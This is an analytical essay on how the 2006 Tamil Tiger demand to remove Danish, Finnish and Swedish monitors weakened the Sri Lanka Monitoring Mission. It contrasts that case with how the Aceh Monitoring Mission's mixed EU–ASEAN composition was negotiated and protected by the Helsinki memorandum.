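Anders Oljelund, the Swedish envoy who visited the Tigers in July, told Reuters that they were part of a wider peace process in which they had to take the international community into account, and that excluding three countries would damage the mission's work and credibility. He did not make a legal argument. According to The Daily Star, he also said that without guarantees of safety and working conditions "we will have to pull out". He thereby showed the Tigers that they could win by refusing to change their position.

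Henricsson took the hardest line. He told Senanayake, in *SLMM chief asks whether LTTE wants to terminate CFA*, that the monitors did not represent the EU and that the agreement was "a package, you either take it or leave it." He asked whether the Tigers wanted to end the truce. As head of mission he had final authority to interpret the agreement, and he was right that a party could not keep it while dropping its duties towards some of the monitors. But his position had two weaknesses: he was interpreting the agreement in a dispute about his own job, and the Tigers could have responded by leaving the agreement on fourteen days' notice, which would have ended the mission.

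Henricsson had foreseen the trouble. In his memo of 18 April, he considered what the Tigers were likely to do and set out a worst case in seven points, including attacks in Colombo. According to *Pawns of Peace*, Norway also warned that a listing would hurt the mission, but did not try to influence the EU's decision. In May a senior diplomat told The Sunday Times that a listing would not affect the mission's operation "in terms of the ceasefire agreement". This was correct as a reading of the agreement, but it did not account for how the Tigers were likely to respond.

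In August Henricsson told AFP that all seven points had come true (Lanka Business Online). He was right about the mission. The violence is weaker evidence for his view, because some of it came before the listing. A suicide bomber attacked the army's commander in central Colombo on 25 April, a week after the memo and a month before the EU acted.

### How the duty to protect became a veto

The Tigers did not need to win the legal argument, because the unarmed monitors depended on them for protection in the areas they dominated. During the summer the Tigers made it known that they would not guarantee the safety of monitors from the three countries after 1 September. This amounted to announcing a breach of Article 3.9, but no court could hear the case and no force could make them comply. If Henricsson ruled against them, they could ignore him, as they had when he ruled against them over the sea.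 The Danish, Finnish and Swedish governments then had to decide whether to leave their citizens in a war zone without the promise of safety that had made it acceptable to send them.

None of this required the Tigers to threaten anybody. Henricsson said that he was "not afraid that the LTTE will send snipers after us" once the deadline passed. But the monitors had reasons to worry besides the Sea Tigers' attack in May. In January someone had attacked the mission's office in the eastern district of Batticaloa, which the five governments condemned in Finland Abroad's *Nordic countries condemn attack on Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission* (2006). Puleedevan had also mentioned paramilitary groups, so the Tigers had already named other suspects for any future attack.

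An objection with little basis in the agreement thus came to work as a veto, because a party that could withdraw its protection from some of the monitors could in practice decide who served, although the three governments strictly speaking still had a choice.

All five contributing states met in Oslo on 29 June (The Daily Star, *Truce monitors hold crisis talks*, 2006) and agreed that the monitors would carry on until further notice. Finland broke with this agreement on 28 July. "We were left with no other choice," said Marita Maunula, the foreign ministry official in charge of the Finnish monitors, in a Reuters report carried by Oneindia (2006). She told AFP the reason was that the Tigers would not guarantee the monitors' safety after the deadline (Lanka Business Online), and she did not concede that Finns could not be neutral.

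Denmark said it would follow Finland unless something changed, and confirmed its withdrawal almost at once. Together the two countries supplied about twenty people to the mission, though reports vary. Sweden, which had the largest contingent of the three as well as the head of mission, waited until 1 August. By then the army had begun a ground offensive in the east and a senior Tiger had called the ceasefire "null and void", so the Swedish government was deciding in much more dangerous conditions than those the five states had discussed in June.

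Lanka Business Online's *Tamil rebels insisting EU monitors must go* (2006) describes Hanssen-Bauer's visit to the Tigers in early August. He had little left to bargain with, because all three countries had already announced that they were leaving. By the end of the month, most of their monitors had left or were about to leave. A handful of Swedes stayed in Colombo to assist their embassy (Lanka Business Online).

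### Staying, leaving together or leaving in stages

According to The Daily Star, some monitors wanted to withdraw the whole mission, while others wanted to ignore the demand and keep working.

If the monitors from the three countries had stayed, the Tigers would have had to either protect people they had rejected or openly break an agreement they claimed to support, and the monitors' safety would have depended on which they chose. A more cautious plan would have kept these monitors in Colombo and other government-held places and left all dealings with the Tigers to the Norwegians and Icelanders. The government was responsible for the monitors' safety in those places and wanted them to stay. *Pawns of Peace* notes that the mission already covered the Tigers' main stronghold largely from an office on the government's side. But the twenty Norwegians and Icelanders could hardly have handled every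 contact with the Tigers, and the Tigers would probably have rejected any ruling that rested on a Dane's inquiries. The bombing in Colombo had also shown that government-held areas were not safe.

The second option was for all five countries to leave together. Had they told the Tigers in June that either everyone would stay or everyone would go, the Tigers would have risked losing a mission they said they wanted. Whether this would have changed their minds depends on how much they valued the mission, which their haste had already put in doubt. Carrying out the threat would also have taken the remaining monitors away from civilians just as the war resumed. Norway wanted to stay, partly because it thought the mission might be useful if the fighting reached a new stalemate. In any case, Henricsson gave up the threat on 4 July by saying there was "no question of a total phase out", as Dawn's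 *Truce monitors to stay in Sri Lanka* (2006) reported. Norway later used a much weaker version of it by leaving some posts empty, partly to show the Tigers the consequences of their decision.

Leaving in stages would have been best for the monitoring, because the district offices could have kept their staff while Norway looked for replacements. This was the plan behind Norway's fifth question, but it required the Tigers to protect the existing monitors for six months, and they refused. It also required the government to agree to amend Article 3.5, which it never clearly did, and new countries to volunteer. Henricsson said there was "no queue of nations" waiting to join.

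In hindsight, a joint threat in June looks like the most promising of these options, though perhaps not by much. The five governments could have made it on their own, whereas staying safely and leaving in stages both required the Tigers to keep protecting people they had rejected. But each government would have had to stick to the threat while answering to its public for its citizens' safety, and their less demanding agreement to carry on until further notice lasted twenty-nine days.

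## What the mission in Sri Lanka lost

The SLMM lost its head of mission and almost half its personnel when the Danish, Finnish and Swedish monitors left. Human Rights Watch called their departure "a devastating blow to the protection of civilians in Sri Lanka". But they left in the same weeks that the truce collapsed, and many of that autumn's problems had already occurred in the spring, when they were all still there.

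### Before and after 1 September 2006

| Contributing state | Monitors in June 2006 | Monitors planned from September 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | about 15 | 20 |
| Iceland | 5 | 10 |
| Denmark, Finland and Sweden | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 30 |

US Embassy Reykjavik's *Iceland* (2006), an August cable, counts five Icelanders, which leaves about 15 Norwegians among the 20 monitors from outside the EU. The two governments had agreed to the September figures, according to Oneindia's *Downsizing Nordic truce monitoring mission to limit its operations* (2006). They took a while to reach that level. Sachini Perera's *SLMM carries on with reduced staff* (2006) counted only 20 monitors in the country, all Norwegian and 14 of them in the north and east, just after the others had left.

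Thirty monitors were still more than the mission had started with in 2002, but the truce was mostly holding then, so the mission's peak is a fairer comparison. According to *Pawns of Peace*, the mission never had more than 45 people in the field. If all ten Icelanders went to the districts when they arrived, it had 24 there.

The mission also reduced its district offices from six to four. It covered Batticaloa from Ampara and Mannar from Vavuniya, and kept its liaison office in Kilinochchi. Norway's ambassador, Brattskar, had expected deeper cuts. According to the US Embassy in Colombo, he told other diplomats in early August that the monitors would be confined to Trincomalee, Kilinochchi and Colombo, with about ten in each. Batticaloa was still a bad place to lose an office, because people there filed 3,815 complaints over the life of the mission, 29 per cent of the total and more than in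 any other district.

There is less evidence on patrols and inquiries. In August the mission's spokesman, Thorfinnur Omarsson, said it would have to do less monitoring in some areas, and told AFP it might not manage to monitor every incident it knew about (Lanka Business Online). In September he told Sachini Perera that the monitors were patrolling as usual and that their methods would not change, though each had more work. The two accounts are compatible if the monitors did the same things less often. By January 2007 the mission at times relied on a rapid response team based in Colombo, which did all the on-site monitoring while the regional offices closed for a workshop (Sunday Observer).

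The number of rulings the mission made does not help to measure the loss. It fell in 2007, but *Pawns of Peace* explains that by then the parties often no longer reported incidents, and that the mission had stopped recording and ruling on violations because there were too many. The fall could therefore have come from having fewer monitors or from heavier fighting.

As he left, Henricsson said that with half the people the mission would do half the job, and that both sides would find it much easier to hide what they were doing (The Daily Star's *New head prepares for mission impossible* (2006)). Lars Johan Sølvberg, a former head of the Norwegian army, succeeded him. Norway now led the monitors and supplied two thirds of them while also acting as mediator, and Brattskar expected this double role to put it under great political pressure.

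The Tigers' demand may not have shortened Henricsson's time with the mission by much. *Pawns of Peace* suggests that he might have been forced out, as Tellefsen was, if the Tigers had not ended his term first.

### The search for replacements

Norway made plans to widen the mission in the autumn of 2005, before it needed to, but carried out only one of them, appointing a head from another country. If it had also added monitors from several non-EU countries that winter, the Tigers' objection would have removed a smaller share of the mission. Both parties would first have had to agree to include countries outside the Nordic region.

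In July 2006 Henricsson told Dawn that he was preparing several alternatives, including new members from outside the EU. Norway looked into whether Switzerland and other states could join. An Icelandic official mentioned Australia, New Zealand and Singapore to American diplomats as possible contributors, but none of these countries joined.

Two of them, Switzerland and Singapore, had sent monitors to Aceh, so they had no general objection to unarmed missions. The main difference was probably the danger. In June, Brattskar had asked his fellow diplomats, "Who would want to sign up?", according to the US Embassy in Colombo. The Tigers' demand created the vacancies, but the violence was a large part of why nobody new would fill them.

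Iceland doubled its contingent, which took up much of its capacity for missions abroad. The country has no army, and US Embassy Reykjavik reported that in November 2006 its ten monitors in Sri Lanka were among only 25 people it had on such missions. The decision was also unpopular with part of the press. On 2 August the leading daily, *Morgunblaðið*, suggested bringing the monitors home, and the prime minister, Geir Haarde, said this might become necessary. Foreign ministry officials told the embassy privately that they did not think the public was ready for the death of an Icelandic peacekeeper. Iceland, which supplied a third of the reduced mission, might therefore have withdrawn after a single casualty.

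Norway could probably have sent more people. It had an army to draw on, and former monitors told the evaluators that money had never been a significant constraint. But it left some posts unfilled, partly to make its point to the Tigers and partly because it thought conditions no longer allowed effective monitoring.

So Norway chose not to fill some of the 27 vacant posts. The Tigers are still responsible for these vacancies, since their demand created them. Norway's second reason matters more here, because the government that knew the mission best evidently doubted that extra monitors would achieve much. Norway may have found this view convenient while it was struggling to recruit, but the mission's record earlier in the year gives it considerable support.

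### A mission already short of people and evidence

On 25 May, four days before the EU listed the Tigers, the mission said that it wanted 15 more monitors and, depending on the situation, possibly another 25 (Lanka Business Online's *Sri Lanka truce monitors seek more manpower, kit* (2006)). It had 60 members at the time, including administrative staff, so Henricsson was considering a mission of up to 100. According to his slides from that period, the new monitors would watch fishing and harvesting, the most important checkpoints, and the High Security Zones, which the army had closed to civilians. Measured against a mission of 100, the mission was already about 40 people short, and the removal increased the shortfall to about 70. These figures are rough because the additional 25 monitors were only a possibility.

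The mission had very few monitors to spare even before it lost some of them. For *Stuck In Conflict, Sri Lanka Monitors Find New Roles*, Apps (2006) went out with Jukka Heiskanen, a Finnish homicide detective working as a monitor near Vavuniya, where four people covered a large area of interlocking government and Tiger territory. Heiskanen was visiting a family who said that soldiers had shot their main breadwinner the week before. "It seems to help that we keep coming here," he said. He was the kind of monitor the mission was about to lose.

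The mission was also failing to establish who was killing whom. According to Henricsson's slides, 454 people were killed between January and May, 269 of them civilians or unidentified. In *Violations of the Ceasefire Agreement* (2006), apparently written in the middle of the year, the mission admitted that it lacked the evidence to rule on most individual killings and that its count of violations no longer reflected the real level. It had neither the mandate nor the resources for police work. As early as 2003, Human Rights Watch had doubted the mission's capacity to investigate political murders.

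By May the mission's leaders had stopped pretending that the truce was working. Two weeks before the listing, Henricsson spoke of a "low intensity war" in Reuters' *Nordic truce monitors say Sri Lanka military and Tamil Tiger rebels* (2006).

### War and locked roads

On 20 July the Tigers closed a sluice gate near Trincomalee and cut off water to people in government territory. The air force bombed Tiger positions, and at the end of the month the army began a ground offensive. Fighting spread to the northern peninsula of Jaffna on 11 August. Human Rights Watch noted that these were the first major military operations by either side since the ceasefire. They began before the monitors from EU states had left.

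The fighting alone stopped much of the monitoring. Omarsson said in August that the mission could not work at full strength in Jaffna because of the "war-like situation" there. "We are supposed to monitor the truce, not the war," he added. The monitors regrouped in Colombo that month, and those who were staying returned to their districts on 24 August. But the Trincomalee team had to work from Habarana, a town well inland, until the situation improved.

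Both sides also kept monitors out. In 2005 the government complained about an airstrip the Tigers had built, and the Tigers refused to let the mission see it. The most serious refusal came from the government in August 2006, after the seventeen aid workers were killed in the eastern town of Muttur. The army would not let Henricsson in, and he told diplomats he thought the government was removing evidence.

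Lack of access to the scene weakened the ruling that Henricsson issued at the end of the month. The mission reasoned that soldiers had been in Muttur at the time, and that it would have been illogical for them to keep monitors out if someone else had done the killing. Amantha Perera's *Monitors Accuse Military of Killing Aid Workers* (2006) reports that a government spokesman said the finding had no scientific basis, and that the medical officer who had examined the bodies said the Tigers had controlled the town. Henricsson may well have been right, but he was relying on an inference from the government's behaviour when he should have had witnesses and forensic evidence. A larger team would have had no more evidence, since the army would have kept it out too.

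The reduced mission still investigated large events. On 26 September Sølvberg sent both parties a report on the fighting since 22 July, which covered Trincomalee, Jaffna and the Tigers' northern territory (US Embassy in Colombo). He ruled that the army had broken the truce by capturing Tiger territory near Trincomalee harbour, and that the Tigers had broken it by attacking in Jaffna. He also found that both had blocked the monitors' access, according to The Daily Star's *Lankan military, rebels violate truce* (2006). The ruling is weak evidence against the claim that the removal crippled the mission, because even a few monitors would notice an offensive that displaces thousands of people. Losing half the monitors was likely to matter for incidents such as village abductions, which are much easier to miss.

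### What the evaluation and the survey add

*Pawns of Peace* is the fullest account of the mission by outsiders. Norad, Norway's development agency, commissioned it from five researchers at the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Bergen and the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. The researchers had full access to the foreign ministry's archives and interviewed every head of the mission except the first, who had died. They also used the mission's own final report, a memoir by an Icelandic monitor, and their own observations in the north and east while the mission was there. They could not interview the Sri Lankan government then in office or the Tigers' leaders, who had died, so their account of the monitoring depends heavily on people who had taken part in it.

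They do blame the removal for some of the damage. They write that it "further clipped the SLMM's wings", and that afterwards the mission had a very limited field presence and could not closely monitor the attacks that followed. But the five conclusions in their chapter on the mission concern its design for peacetime, its poor preparation for undeclared war, the vagueness of the Ceasefire Agreement, Norway's conflicting roles and the monitors' inability to reduce violations. None mentions the loss of three contributing states. They write that the monitors "never had a major influence on the turn of events".

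The account based on interviews with former monitors makes little of the Tigers' demand. This is telling because the monitors had an obvious interest in blaming their failure on someone else, and the demand gave them a ready excuse. One former monitor said that once the parties no longer listened to anything, it was time to pack and go home. A former head of mission felt that "the whole construction of the SLMM made no sense any more". The evaluators' main criticism of the last phase is that the mission stayed too long and gave both parties diplomatic cover for a war they were already fighting.

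The survey by Höglund and Wennerström was more systematic and traced how the monitors' views of their mandate and organisation changed between 2002 and 2008. Its pessimistic conclusions about such missions in an escalating conflict fit the view that the SLMM was failing anyway. But the survey measured what monitors thought of the mission, not what the mission could find out. Anyone who served through 2006 experienced the escalation and the removal at the same time, so their opinions cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

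Verjee cites research on other ceasefires which found that the presence of outside monitors is the factor most strongly correlated with how long they last. The research compares ceasefires with and without monitors, so it does not show whether losing 27 of them mattered in Sri Lanka, which had monitors until the end. Verjee also stresses that violence often continues in front of credible monitors, and uses Sri Lanka as one of four cases.

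### If the 57 had stayed

If the Tigers had dropped their demand in July and the war had gone on as it did, the mission would have kept its offices in Batticaloa and Mannar, and more monitors would have visited families like the one near Vavuniya. This was the work the mission did best. *Pawns of Peace* credits the mission with settling quarrels over land, calming confrontations at checkpoints and persuading the Tigers to release some of the children they had recruited. It also notes that the local committees kept working when other channels between the two sides had broken down. Human Rights Watch (2008) thought the mission had lacked the mandate and capacity to protect people even at full strength, but found that individual monitors had given some protection to people at risk. Its earlier talk of a devastating blow was too strong for the mission as a whole, but perhaps not for a family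 who had relied on a monitor's visits.

These benefits would probably not have lasted long. In 2007 the mission withdrew to Colombo for a time, saying that the parties could no longer honour their security guarantees. Any extra monitors would then have been waiting in Colombo too. They would have been most useful between September 2006 and some point in 2007, in districts where people could still reach them.

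The monitors who left would have made little difference to the largest cases, in which lack of access hampered the mission more than lack of staff. They probably would not have stopped the war either. The government wanted them to stay, and the evaluators found that the mission was not decisive in either side's military calculations. The timing still makes it possible that the prospect of fewer witnesses encouraged both sides to fight, since the Tigers made their demand a month before they closed the sluice gate.

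On this evidence, the removal explains most of the loss of local monitoring in autumn 2006, a small part of the mission's failure to investigate major crimes, and almost none of the return to war. No source measures these shares, and another reader might give the removal somewhat more weight, especially in the east.

In December 2006 Norway offered to withdraw the mission, but the government and the Tigers both asked it to stay and to send more monitors. *Pawns of Peace* attributes these requests to the mission's usefulness to both sides as a channel of communication and a "diplomatic fig leaf". The government told Norway that contact with the Tigers might still be useful because nobody knew how the war would end.

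A year later the government was confident enough to do without the channel, and on 2 January 2008 it announced it was leaving the ceasefire. A mission of 57 would also have had to leave. Two weeks later Sølvberg signed the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission's farewell statement, in which he blamed the decline on distrust between the parties and their lack of progress on critical issues, and did not mention the departure of the Danes, Finns and Swedes.

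## How Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement agreed on nationalities

Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had already seen one group of foreign monitors fail before they accepted the Aceh Monitoring Mission (AMM). That failure shaped the new mission more than any dislike of a particular country did.

### The truce of 2002 and 2003

On 9 December 2002 the two sides signed a Cessation of Hostilities Agreement in Geneva. The Henry Dunant Centre, a private Swiss organisation, mediated the agreement and organised the monitoring through a Joint Security Committee. The Straits Times (2002) reported that the first 72 monitors deployed on 28 December in twelve teams of six. Each team had two members from the government's security forces, two from GAM and two foreign officers from Thailand or the Philippines. So 48 of the 72 monitors belonged to the forces whose conduct they were supposed to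 investigate.

The truce collapsed within about five months. In Accord (2008), a journal issue on the Aceh peace process, Huber describes how the committee broke down. In February 2003 the military's representatives rejected two findings against the government, and senior commanders openly questioned the committee's neutrality. GAM then vetoed action on a case against its own side. The Thai and Filipino officers could not break the deadlock. By March, mobs instigated by the security forces were attacking the committee's premises, and in May Indonesia imposed martial law.

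The commanders attacked the committee as a whole, and Huber's account gives no sign that either side objected to Thais or Filipinos because of their nationality. Indonesia invited both countries back in 2005. Feith (2007), in *The Aceh Peace Process*, recalls that a few of his Southeast Asian monitors had served in Aceh during the earlier truce.

The two sides learned different things from the collapse. Officials in Jakarta believed that GAM had used the lull to strengthen its fight for independence, according to the East-West Center's summary of a study by Aspinall. They had some grounds for this belief, as Beeck reports in *Re-paving the road to peace* that GAM smuggled in weapons, collected taxes and appointed new officers during the truce. So Indonesia had good reason to want monitors who would take GAM's weapons away. Two of GAM's negotiators, M. Nur Djuli and Nurdin Abdul Rahman, write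 in Accord that the earlier effort had involved the international community too little.

Martti Ahtisaari, who mediated in 2005, also learned from it, telling Accord that "NGOs should not monitor peace agreements." Feith agreed, and credited the AMM's success partly to states running it and having some leverage over the parties. The private organisation in Geneva had no such leverage when Indonesian generals rejected its findings.

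### Who proposed the Europeans and who the Southeast Asians

The United Nations had more experience of this work than anyone, but Aspinall (2008) reports in *Peace without justice?* that the Indonesian government made clear from the start that the UN would not be welcome in Aceh. In 1999 the UN had organised the referendum in which East Timor, then an Indonesian province, voted for independence. *Aceh Peace Process (1999 2005) Keys to Final Solution* traces Indonesia's mistrust further back, to fruitless UN talks on East Timor between 1983 and 1999, and suggests that this disappointment may be why Indonesia turned to private mediators for Aceh. Those mediators had also failed by 2005.

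Ahtisaari told Accord that he had felt "from very early stages" that monitoring would be crucial and that the EU should take part. Antje Herrberg, who worked for his organisation, the Crisis Management Initiative, recalls in the same issue that monitoring came up in the first round of talks, in January 2005. Feith says the parties looked for a suitable monitoring body during the third of the five rounds. Both accounts can be right if Ahtisaari raised the idea in winter and the parties took it up in spring.

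The Southeast Asian half of the mission was Indonesia's idea. According to Ahtisaari, the government had already been looking for a role for ASEAN, of which Indonesia was a member. Schulze (2007), in *Mission Not So Impossible*, reports that the government objected to a purely European force. Braud and Grevi, in a 2005 study for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, found that leaving the monitoring to neighbouring countries alone was also politically sensitive.

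There is less evidence of what GAM asked for. In Accord, GAM's two negotiators describe the arguments over autonomy, troops and local parties in detail but do not discuss the choice of monitors, so it was probably not a major dispute. They clearly wanted foreigners with influence. When Ahtisaari told them in the first round that they and the government were not negotiating as equals, they threatened to leave. They had Norway in mind as an alternative, because Norwegians had approached them while working on the Sri Lankan conflict. In the last round they let 14,700 soldiers stay in Aceh, up from the 4,000 they had first proposed, after the mediators gave "strong assurances" that the AMM would keep those soldiers to external defence.

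GAM was also easier to satisfy because it was weak. A European Commission official told Schulze that the movement had been two or three months from total defeat. In that position it might have accepted monitors it did not much like.

So Ahtisaari proposed the EU, Indonesia excluded the UN and insisted on Southeast Asians, and GAM accepted a combination that gave it the European involvement it had lacked in 2003. This account relies heavily on what Ahtisaari and his colleagues said after the mission had succeeded. Aspinall, who drew on about 80 interviews, supports the main points but makes the choice of the EU sound less inspired. A senior EU official told him that the EU became the candidate once it was clear that the UN was unavailable and there were "no other takers".

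Many EU governments did not want the job either. Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and France supported a mission, while most others thought the EU should concentrate on the Balkans and Africa. Indonesia sent its formal invitation on 12 July, as the last round of talks began. Two weeks later, Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, overcame the remaining reluctance by telling member states that the EU had to go to Aceh.

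On 1 and 2 August, EU and ASEAN planners met in Jakarta and agreed that the EU would lead, ASEAN would supply the principal deputy head, and monitors would work in mixed teams. Under what Feith calls "the rule", a European team leader had an Asian deputy and vice versa. The arrangement also had practical advantages, because most of the Asian monitors spoke the local language and many were Muslims, whereas Schulze found that the Europeans had too few Indonesian speakers.

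Norway and Switzerland joined later with three monitors each. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Aceh Monitor Mission (AMM)* says Indonesia and GAM chose the whole group jointly. Both did accept it, but this leaves out how much more say Indonesia had.

### The memorandum's monitoring clauses

Indonesia and GAM agreed in Article 5.1 of the Helsinki memorandum that the EU and contributing ASEAN states would establish the monitoring mission. They thus accepted monitors from any of the EU's 25 members without knowing which would send people. The parties in Sri Lanka had done much the same when their Ceasefire Agreement referred to "Nordic countries". The Aceh mission's tasks, listed in Article 5.2, included ruling on alleged violations as well as observing them.

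Article 5.3 left the status of mission agreement to Indonesia and the EU, and it required ASEAN states that Indonesia had invited to accept that agreement in writing. Indonesia could therefore choose among its neighbours, while GAM had no right to invite or refuse anyone. The five ASEAN states that sent monitors had all been members before 1995. Vietnam, which joined that year, and the later members, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia, sent none.

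This was selection by nationality, though nobody had to call it that. Indonesia could keep out monitors from a particular neighbour by not inviting that country, without accusing it of bias or sending any monitor home. The Tamil Tigers, by contrast, made their demand four years after monitors from EU states had started work.

Articles 5.4 to 5.6 committed both parties to support the mission and provide it with safe working conditions. Under Article 5.7, monitors could move freely, the mission could carry out only its agreed tasks, and neither party could veto its actions or control its operations.

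The clause makes more sense if it also ruled out objections to monitors' nationality, because a party that could send home the monitors investigating it would gain some control over the investigation. A narrow reading would leave room for such objections, since the clause concerns what the mission does and not who belongs to it. The earlier truce also supports the broader reading. Both sides had paralysed the Joint Security Committee by blocking findings they disliked, and Ahtisaari's team had studied that failure before drafting the new agreement.

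Article 5.8 made Indonesia responsible for the security of all the monitors. In Sri Lanka, the Tigers drove out three contributing states by withdrawing their promise of protection. GAM could not easily have done the same, because it gave only a general pledge of safe conditions and was not responsible for protecting the monitors in any part of Aceh. It could still have hidden its weapons or refused to cooperate. Only Indonesia could have vetoed monitors by withdrawing protection. Braud and Grevi write that the planners hesitated before they accepted Indonesian protection, and this may be one reason why.

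A dispute about a monitor's nationality would have fallen under Article 6. The head of mission would try to settle it with the parties and could make a binding decision. If that failed, he would take it to Indonesia's security minister and GAM's leaders, and Ahtisaari, as chairman of the Crisis Management Initiative, would make the final decision. In Sri Lanka, Henricsson had to interpret the Ceasefire Agreement in a dispute about his own job, whereas an objection to Feith could have gone to Ahtisaari, who was outside the mission and whom both parties had already accepted.

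### The status of mission agreement

Indonesia and the EU set out the mission's legal standing in an exchange of letters, which the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2005/765/CFSP* (2005) reproduces in full. GAM was not a party to it. The agreement has no clause that allows Indonesia to refuse or expel a monitor, and several of its provisions would have made this difficult:

- The head of mission had to inform the foreign ministry of the number and names of the monitors. He did not have to ask for its approval.
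- Indonesia had to help monitors enter the country, grant them any permits they needed to stay, and exempt them from visa rules.
- Indonesia could not arrest or prosecute them. Only the contributing state or EU institution concerned could waive a monitor's immunity from criminal prosecution.
- Indonesia had to respect the mission's autonomy and its "unitary nature", which is hard to reconcile with accepting some contributing states and rejecting others.

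Indonesia had one possible argument that it could still refuse or expel individual members of the mission. Its letter stated that "for the GoI" (the government of Indonesia) the arrangement was based on the law by which it had ratified the Convention on Special Missions, a 1969 UN treaty on temporary missions that one state sends to another. Article 8 of the convention allows the host to decline any member of a mission without giving reasons, and Article 12 allows it to expel a member in the same way.

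The EU would have had good replies. It was not a state, it had accepted the detailed provisions in the letters, and those provisions required it only to supply names. Still, the argument was stronger than any the Tigers had, because Indonesia was a recognised state and had put the convention in writing. The powers also apply to one person at a time, so each refusal would formally be an objection to an individual. But a host that doesn't have to give reasons could refuse every Dutch monitor in turn, and nobody could prove that nationality was the reason.

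The agreement's expiry date gave Indonesia more reliable leverage. The agreement would lapse on 15 March 2006 unless both parties to it agreed to extend it by up to six months. If Indonesia had come to dislike the mix of nationalities, it could have asked for a different one as a condition of renewal, without breaking any promise. GAM had no equivalent right under the agreement, although in practice an extension that it opposed would have been little use.

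### The objections in Jakarta

Four days after the parties signed the memorandum, Indonesian politicians criticized the mission. The Jakarta Post's *Criticism mounts against Aceh foreign monitors* (2005) quotes Sutradara Gintings, a legislator from the party of Megawati Sukarnoputri, who had imposed martial law as president in 2003. He complained that the mission could make binding rulings that "cannot be vetoed", and that the government had given this power to "people who don't grasp the spirit of Indonesia". Kiki Syahnakrie, a retired general, asked who could ensure the monitors' independence and prevent a repeat of East Timor.

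The critics were right that the memorandum gave foreigners the power to make binding decisions about events inside Indonesia, and that the government had given up any veto over them. The foreign minister, Hassan Wirayuda, replied that the monitors came at Indonesia's invitation, to help carry out an agreement that served its interests, and that the memorandum and the status of mission agreement would bind them. This was a good answer to the charge that the government had internationalised a domestic problem, but it did not address the lack of a veto. Theo Sambuaga, who chaired the parliamentary committee on defence and foreign affairs, addressed that more directly, saying that a neutral third party needed enough power to stop either side from cheating.

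Neither critic singled out a country. Gintings objected to foreigners having any authority, which they would still have had if more Malaysians had replaced the Europeans. His objection could have ended the mission if parliament had taken it up, but it gave the government no reason to send home any one group of monitors. Feith seems to have thought that opposition to the mission would depend on its results. He told Brummitt (2005), in *Chief monitor confident of lasting peace in Aceh*, that political resistance could grow if GAM did not begin to disarm on time.

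### A Dutch head of mission and help from Sweden

The Dutch were the nationality most likely to cause trouble in Aceh, because the Netherlands invaded the independent sultanate in 1873 and held most of Indonesia as a colony until the 1940s. Yet Feith, the Dutchman who led the mission, was one of the first three members of the EU team to arrive, with two Finns, on 30 July 2005 (Jakarta Post's *EU monitors arrive in Aceh, prep for peace process* (2005)). The Dutch armed forces also sent five people. The politicians who criticised the mission in August did not mention Feith's nationality in the remarks the Jakarta Post printed, and neither Indonesia's chief negotiator nor GAM's two negotiators complain about it in Accord. Some officers or villagers may have resented having a Dutchman in charge without telling a journalist, but any objection had no visible effect.

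One likely reason is that Indonesians and Acehnese had both fought the Dutch, so neither had cause to think that a Dutch diplomat would side with the other. In Sri Lanka in 2006, by contrast, the EU had just penalised the Tigers and not the government. Dutch involvement also had advantages. The Dutch government had helped to pay for the Helsinki talks, and Braud and Grevi note that the Dutch were the only Europeans who knew much about the region.

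Indonesia accepted a large Swedish role in the mission, although GAM's political leaders had lived in exile in Sweden for years, which could have given Indonesia another reason to distrust Swedish monitors. Sweden gave the mission over €4 million worth of logistical support, more than any other country, and a team from its rescue services agency supported the whole operation. Indonesia had also sought Sweden's help before the mission. Its chief negotiator, Hamid Awaluddin, recalls in Accord that Vice-President Jusuf Kalla asked several ambassadors, including Sweden's, to have their governments press the exiled leaders to negotiate. A government that saw Sweden as GAM's patron could have made the same request, but it is unlikely to have welcomed so much Swedish help in Aceh.

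According to Beeck, Indonesia invited its neighbours Thailand and the Philippines to help collect GAM's weapons, even though some of the imported ones had reportedly come from Thailand and the southern Philippines.

### A movement the EU had not listed

The EU had kept a list of terrorist organisations since December 2001, and GAM was not on it. Indonesian commanders had called GAM's fighters terrorists as early as 1990, but no EU government had formally adopted that view. GAM therefore had no basis for the argument that the Tigers made in 2006, after the EU listed them. If the EU had listed GAM, the Tigers' rule would have excluded monitors from all EU member states. Those states supplied the head of mission and most of the 125 European monitors in Schulze's count of 218.

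A ban could also have prevented the talks. The EU had stopped receiving the Tigers' delegations even before it listed them. GAM's leaders lived in one EU country and negotiated in another, and an EU grant of up to €269,375 paid for part of the mediation. If the EU had likewise refused to receive GAM's delegations, Ahtisaari could not have brought the parties together in Helsinki, and the question of European monitors might never have arisen.

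An asset freeze like the one the EU later imposed on the Tigers would also have made it legally risky to fund help for GAM's former members, at least until lawyers had decided whether that counted as funding the movement. On 1 September 2005 the European Commission proposed spending €4 million on GAM's released prisoners and demobilised fighters. Indonesia chose to pay the fighters itself, but the EU funded help for the prisoners.

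GAM might still have accepted European monitors if the EU had listed it as a terrorist organisation. It was close to defeat, it badly wanted foreign states involved, and it had stayed at the table after Ahtisaari denied it equal status with the government. But its leaders would have had to persuade their fighters to surrender weapons to officials from governments that had formally called them terrorists. According to Braud and Grevi, the fighters refused to hand their weapons to Indonesian forces and wanted a reliable third party to take them. The EU had not listed GAM, so it could still take that role in 2005.

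## How the Aceh mission kept the parties' acceptance

About 80 European and Southeast Asian monitors were in Aceh on 15 August 2005, the day Indonesia and GAM signed the Helsinki memorandum. The EU could not legally launch the AMM until September, so it and its Asian partners put together an interim team in twelve days. Feith admits to "bending the rules a bit". Until the formal launch, the team worked under the diplomatic cover of its members' embassies, according to *The Role of European Aceh Monitoring Mission (AMM) in Indonesia* (Zulham, 2015). Schulze reports that the first arrivals had no funds and no working mobile phones.

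The early start let GAM hand over its first weapons on the day the AMM launched. It also gave the team a month to explain itself to the army and police, who suspected a hidden agenda and were reluctant to share information, according to Beeck. In those weeks the team set up the Commission on Security Arrangements, which the mission chaired.

### Mixed teams and weekly meetings

The mission paired Europeans with Southeast Asians, starting with its leadership. Feith's principal deputy was a Thai three-star general for the first six months and a Malaysian two-star general after that. Most of the Southeast Asian monitors had a military background and peacekeeping experience, mainly with the UN. They usually left after six months, but a few stayed throughout, including the officer who ran the mission's reporting and analysis.

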